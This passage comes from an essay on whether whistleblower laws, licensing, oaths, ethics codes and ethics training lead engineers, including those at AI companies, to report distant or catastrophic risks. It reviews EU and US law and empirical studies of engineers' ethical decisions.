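The 2019 European directive protects more people, covering almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it extends to family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A person may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or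 manifest danger to the public interest.

European law protects only reports of a breach, but the AI Act creates duties that an AI company can breach by neglecting a distant danger. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. An employee who knows that her company skipped this assessment can therefore report a breach without showing that a catastrophe is likely. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. But the act generally does not apply to research and testing before release, which is when the break-ins of 2026 took place. An engineer in California could write to the AI Office, but European law could do little to protect her job.

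Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending in November. Neither version had become law by early December, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January.

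The bill would protect a worker who reports that a company has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues welcome this standard because federal law has used it for government employees for decades and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. The standard is less helpful for long-run risks. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered the case of Teresa Chambers, whom the government had dismissed as chief of the US Park Police after she told *The Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. The court held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. It also said that a danger should not qualify if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions,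 and that near harms deserve more weight than distant ones.

A one per cent chance of disaster in twenty years is a weak case on the first two of those questions. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase, and if judges interpret the AI laws this way, the engineer should again report the company's present failure, such as a missing test, as well as her forecast. New York's existing law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even when no law has been broken, and it raises the same difficulty.

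Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that an earlier draft of the package included whistleblower protections. But the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any new AI legislation is still unclear.

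### Whether anyone has used these routes

There appears to be no public record of anyone reporting a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but this is weak evidence that nobody has, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests. The state attorney general must publish anonymized summaries of these reports every year, starting in January 2027. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case about public nuisance and unfair business practices, not one that began with an insider's report.

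Insiders have used older laws to report AI companies. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. They were worried about AI safety, but the violation they could report was of securities rules. New York's attorney general has since invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

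A report also needs a recipient who can act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), but that power would not cover a danger expected in twenty years.

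### The cost of false alarms

Careless warnings waste investigators' time, can ruin the reputation of people who did nothing wrong, and make the next warning easier to ignore. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 projects are dangerous and 1,000 are safe, and that one engineer on each is deciding whether to report it. If 80% of those on dangerous projects report, and 5% of those on safe ones do so by mistake, the authorities receive 8 true warnings and 50 false ones, so only 14% of the warnings are true. If engineers halved the false alarms by checking their worries more carefully, the share would rise to 24%. But if a demand for better proof also deterred half of the engineers with true warnings, the share would fall back to 14%, and the authorities would miss four more dangerous projects.

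False alarms are also hard to recognize when the danger is unlikely. If a hundred engineers each correctly report a one per cent chance of disaster, about 99 of the disasters will never happen, and most of those engineers will seem to have panicked. It is fairer to judge them by the evidence they had at the time. The laws mostly do this by protecting people who had reasonable grounds for what they reported, even if they turn out to be wrong. The EU directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods. California's rules are less consistent. LawAI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use a company's anonymous channel but must have "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still lose her job without a remedy under SB 53.

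Fear of exaggerating can do harm too. In ASCE (2014), an engineer named Perdon suspected that advice against "sensationalist" language sometimes came more from self-interest than from concern for accuracy. If the water off a coast really is a "toxic sea of sludge", an accurate description will sound sensational. Perdon thought keeping quiet about such conditions to avoid losing business was a serious violation of the code.

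A mistaken report does much less harm if it is confidential than if it is public, so an engineer should normally go to a regulator before a newspaper.

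## Whether codes, training and licensing change what engineers do

Whistleblower laws make it safer for engineers to report a danger, but don't require them to. Doctors who ignore their professional duties can lose the right to practise. Most engineers face no such penalty, so whether they fulfil their duties depends largely on conscience and on whether anyone has taught them to notice dangers.

### Who needs a licence

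Each American state licenses engineers, usually after an accredited degree, two exams and about four years of supervised work. Licensing turns parts of a code of ethics into law, because state boards have their own versions of the paramountcy clause and can revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks them. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineers had approved a change without calculating its effect, and it doubled the load on a connection. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers it held responsible.

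A licence can also give an engineer a veto. Authorities generally won't accept plans for a large building without a licensed engineer's seal. If the engineer refuses to seal unsafe plans, the owner has to find another who is willing to risk their own licence. This weakens the replaceability argument, because the same rule binds the replacement.

The engineer with the one-in-a-hundred worry probably has no licence to lose. Every state exempts some kinds of engineers, and many exempt those who work in-house for a manufacturer or other business. In an article that Elden quotes in *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, Paul Spinden, a judge and law professor who had led Missouri's case over the walkways, estimated that about 80% of American engineers never seek a licence. He pointed out that no state excuses doctors or lawyers from licensing because a company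 employs them, and he suspected that the exemption for engineers owed more to industry's political power than to concern for the public.

Professional societies can discipline unlicensed members, but expulsion does a member little harm, since nobody has to belong to IEEE or ACM to get a job. The University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024) concludes that there is "no widespread way to hold engineers in the workforce accountable" for unethical conduct.

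The computing profession came close to adopting licences but decided against them. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. ACM's council came out against licensing in 1999, and the next year ACM left a joint project with IEEE's Computer Society because the project had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM argued that a licence would assure the public that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to give that assurance. David Parnas, who had resigned from the missile-defence panel over unreliable software, disagreed and supported licensing. American engineering boards introduced a software exam in 2013 but dropped it after April 2019, because only 81 people had taken it in six years. Few software engineers had any reason to take it because of the industrial exemption.

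ACM's objection is stronger for frontier AI than it was for ordinary software. An exam can test whether a candidate knows how to calculate the load on a connection, but engineers have no agreed method for showing that a very capable AI model is safe. A licensing board could still punish an engineer for hiding a test result or approving a model that nobody had tested. It would have more trouble punishing one for ignoring a one per cent risk of harm twenty years away, because boards, like courts, judge engineers largely by what competent colleagues do.

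Licensing does not always improve conduct either. A 2015 White House review of licensed occupations reported that most research had found no gain in quality or safety, though it cautioned that quality is hard to measure. The studies covered many kinds of work, few of them similar to engineering work such as bridge design.

### The comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology at Oxford, explained in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) why he expected codes to do less for AI than for medicine. By then companies and governments had published dozens of statements of AI ethics, many of them built on principles like those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacked four things that make such principles work for doctors:

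- **A shared aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient first. AI developers mostly serve companies, whose interests can conflict with those of users.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have had centuries to work out what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and a large stock of past cases to turn "do no harm" into decisions. Developers have few tested ways of turning "fairness" into code.
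- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose a licence. Developers who ignore a code usually face neither.

One reply is that principles can be useful without being enforceable. Elizabeth Seger accepted in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that high-level principles give developers little practical guidance, but thought they could gradually change a field's culture and what its members expect of one another. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether a field's culture has changed or its members have only learned to talk about ethics.

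Civil engineering is another counterexample. Civil engineers have no patients, and they also work for paying clients whose interests can conflict with the public's, yet they have developed fairly effective rules for preventing structural collapse. A shared aim therefore seems less essential than Mittelstadt suggests. His points about methods and accountability are harder to answer, because civil engineers have both and AI developers mostly don't.

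Medicine had to build its system of accountability, and the AI field could build one too. Mittelstadt largely agreed, and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. Since then, California and the European Union have imposed duties on AI companies, but not on the individuals who work for them. Medicine is also an imperfect model, because American doctors already had licences and a code in 1932, when the Public Health Service began a study in Tuskegee that left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis for forty years.

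### What an oath adds

In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Joseph Rotblat, who had not been allowed to say why he left Los Alamos, called for a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists. He later endorsed a pledge written by an American student group, whose signers promise to consider the ethics of their work before they act and not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people. The word "intended" makes this a weak promise about catastrophic risk, because an AI developer who causes a disaster by accident has still kept it.

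Students in Argentina had already put a similar idea into practice. In 1988 they organized a symposium on disarmament that proposed an oath for scientists, and the science faculty of the University of Buenos Aires then used it at graduations for more than two decades (Lemarchand, 2010, *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*). Lemarchand collected proposals for such oaths and found that they were most frequent around 1986, when the number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at 70,586. Fear evidently leads scientists to write oaths, but a count of proposals can't show whether people who swore an oath behaved differently.

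In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025), Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposed a "Hinton Oath" for AI engineers, named after Geoffrey Hinton. It covers long-run risk more directly than Rotblat's oath. Engineers would promise to ask about long-term consequences before deployment and pledge, "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." Read strictly, this would forbid releasing a downloadable AI model, since nobody can recall the copies. Suskind offered the text as a starting point and proposed no body to interpret or enforce it.

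An oath could still be useful even if nobody enforces it. Michael Davis's fair-play argument applies to people who claim to be engineers, and many AI researchers don't, but anyone who has sworn an oath has made an actual promise. If most of a team has sworn it, each member also has reason to think that others may refuse too. As in the earlier example of the project with 100 engineers, one refusal can achieve much more when colleagues are also likely to refuse.

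Some experimental evidence suggests that promises work without penalties. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who then played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income. Ten of the oaths significantly increased honest reporting, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But the players swore just before facing a small temptation, and they knew exactly what honesty required. An engineer might have to remember a graduation oath fifteen years later, with her job at stake, and decide for herself whether a system counts as one that nobody can control.

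### Whether reading a code changes decisions

The most direct test of a computing code is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations involving issues such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem and being honest with customers. The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference in any situation.

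One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and cut a car's pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those who had not, a gap small enough to be chance. The willingness of so many experienced developers to cheat an emissions test is more troubling than the code's lack of effect.

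McNamara and colleagues assigned people at random, so the two groups should have differed only by chance before anyone saw the code. But with about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 25 percentage points, even though a code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having. It also measured what people said they would do after a brief look at a code, whereas a professional society hopes its members will absorb its code over a career. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, though others found no effect.

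None of the 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen story was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 were. The students weren't randomly assigned to learn the story, so those who followed the news may already have been more careful. If knowing the story did make students refuse, a course on past disasters might achieve more than a list of principles.

### Whether engineering students stop caring

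Erin Cech, a sociologist, followed 326 engineering students at four Massachusetts colleges from their first year until 18 months after graduation. She asked how much they valued professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social goals such as improving society. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she reported that the students' concern for these things declined during their studies. It did not recover among those who took engineering jobs, according to UNC Charlotte's *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*. Students who thought their programme emphasized ethical and social issues tended to care more later.

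Following the same people over time is much better than comparing this year's first-years with this year's seniors, who may have been different from the start. It still can't show that engineering courses caused the decline, because people change between 18 and 22 for many reasons. The sample was also unusual, since 55% of the students attended MIT, according to Cech's slides on the study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*

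A later study, *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024), did not find the same decline. It surveyed students at four other American universities between 2015 and 2019 and repeated Cech's questions about social goals in nearly the same words. The average score fell only from 2.97 to 2.95, compared with a fall from 2.94 to 2.74 in Cech's study. By their final year, more of the students rejected the claims that an engineer's first duty is to the employer and that risky uses of a technology are entirely the users' responsibility.

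These students had volunteered for a survey about ethics, and only 226 of the original 757 completed all three rounds. Those who dropped out had given similar answers at the start, but they may have lost interest in ethics later. Even so, the claim that engineering education generally makes students care less now looks doubtful, though it may be true of some colleges or some generations.

The kind of teaching may matter more than the amount. In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) asked 1,675 first-year students in the United States, China and the Netherlands three of Cech's questions. Students who had been taught ethics within their other classes rated all three concerns more highly, but a general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference. Each student answered only once, so the survey can't show that the teaching changed anyone's views. Country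 mattered more than any kind of course. American students gave the highest ratings and Dutch students the lowest.

### Whether trained engineers act

For *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), Cech and Cynthia Finelli, an engineering professor, surveyed more than 500 working engineers, a sample they describe as representative of the United States. They report that engineers whose classes had covered their duties to the public were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on one. In an article for The Conversation, Cech and a colleague put the differences at 30% for noticing an issue and 52% for taking action. Training from employers or professional societies made comparatively little difference, and nearly a third of the engineers had never had any.

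The second figure partly reflects the first, because people can't act on a problem they haven't noticed. If both percentages refer to all the engineers surveyed, those with training were only about 17% more likely to act once they had noticed a problem (1.52 divided by 1.30). Training may therefore work mainly by helping engineers notice problems.

This survey comes closest to measuring conduct, but it relies on engineers' own reports. Engineers who acted on a problem may be more likely to remember an ethics class from twenty years earlier. Students who already cared about the public may have chosen courses that covered it. Training could also teach people to describe an ordinary disagreement as an ethical issue, which would raise the figures without making anyone safer. A stronger study would randomly assign some students to the training and check years later what they had reported to their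 employers.

*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes a seven-week course on practical skills such as finding the right regulator, understanding whistleblower protections and writing a newspaper article. Students seem to need this. When the researchers asked master's students whether they felt equipped to deal with an unethical situation, one replied, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" By the end of the course, students worried more about technology's effect on privacy and security, and said they knew more ways to intervene. But only 16 students took part, all by choice, with no comparison group. The survey also ended with the course, before any of them had to risk a job by intervening.

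### What researchers write when they have to consider consequences

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, for example by writing "not applicable". Three-quarters of the papers on theory included an attempt at a statement, even though their authors had explicit permission to decline.

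The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's GPT-3 language model and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) closely examined 300 statements and found that some authors described only benefits.

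Distant dangers do not seem to have been prominent in the statements. The most common social topics were privacy, bias and robustness. The word "safety" appeared only 202 times, so at least 89% of the statements did not contain it. One paper covered only immediate effects, such as those within six months. The statements are good evidence of what researchers will write when a conference requires a statement, but they don't show whether anyone changed a project as a result.

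NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021, and authors can answer "No" to its question about whether they discuss both positive and negative effects. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and explains that it mentions only a benefit. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of one subfield, criticizes such checklists for making ethics look like bureaucracy.

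Another conference, ICLR, lets reviewers flag a paper for ethical problems, and its records are public, so researchers can see what authors did next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and traced 446 of them to a later version. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had changed mainly the wording. In the other 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people or adding a safety test.

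The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection, which supports Mittelstadt's point about accountability. The 17% could be too low, because authors who abandoned a project over an ethical concern would not have resubmitted. It could also be too high, because some of the 76 may have changed their methods for other reasons.

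### The missing evidence on distant harms

None of these studies measures how engineers respond to a possible catastrophe or to a harm decades away. Cech's question about understanding the consequences of technology comes closest, but it doesn't specify how large or distant those consequences might be. The ICLR flags Nishi and colleagues examined in detail concerned harmful applications, discrimination, research practice, and privacy, security and safety.

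Results about nearer harms may not apply to long-run or catastrophic risks. McNamara and colleagues cite research linking ethical decisions to the size of the consequences and how soon they will arrive. A million possible deaths should make an engineer more likely to act, and a delay of twenty years less likely, but nobody knows which matters more to working engineers. Researchers could find out without much difficulty by describing the same fault to several hundred engineers, randomly varying the size, probability and date of the possible harm, and asking each engineer to write the memo, if any, that they would send to their manager.
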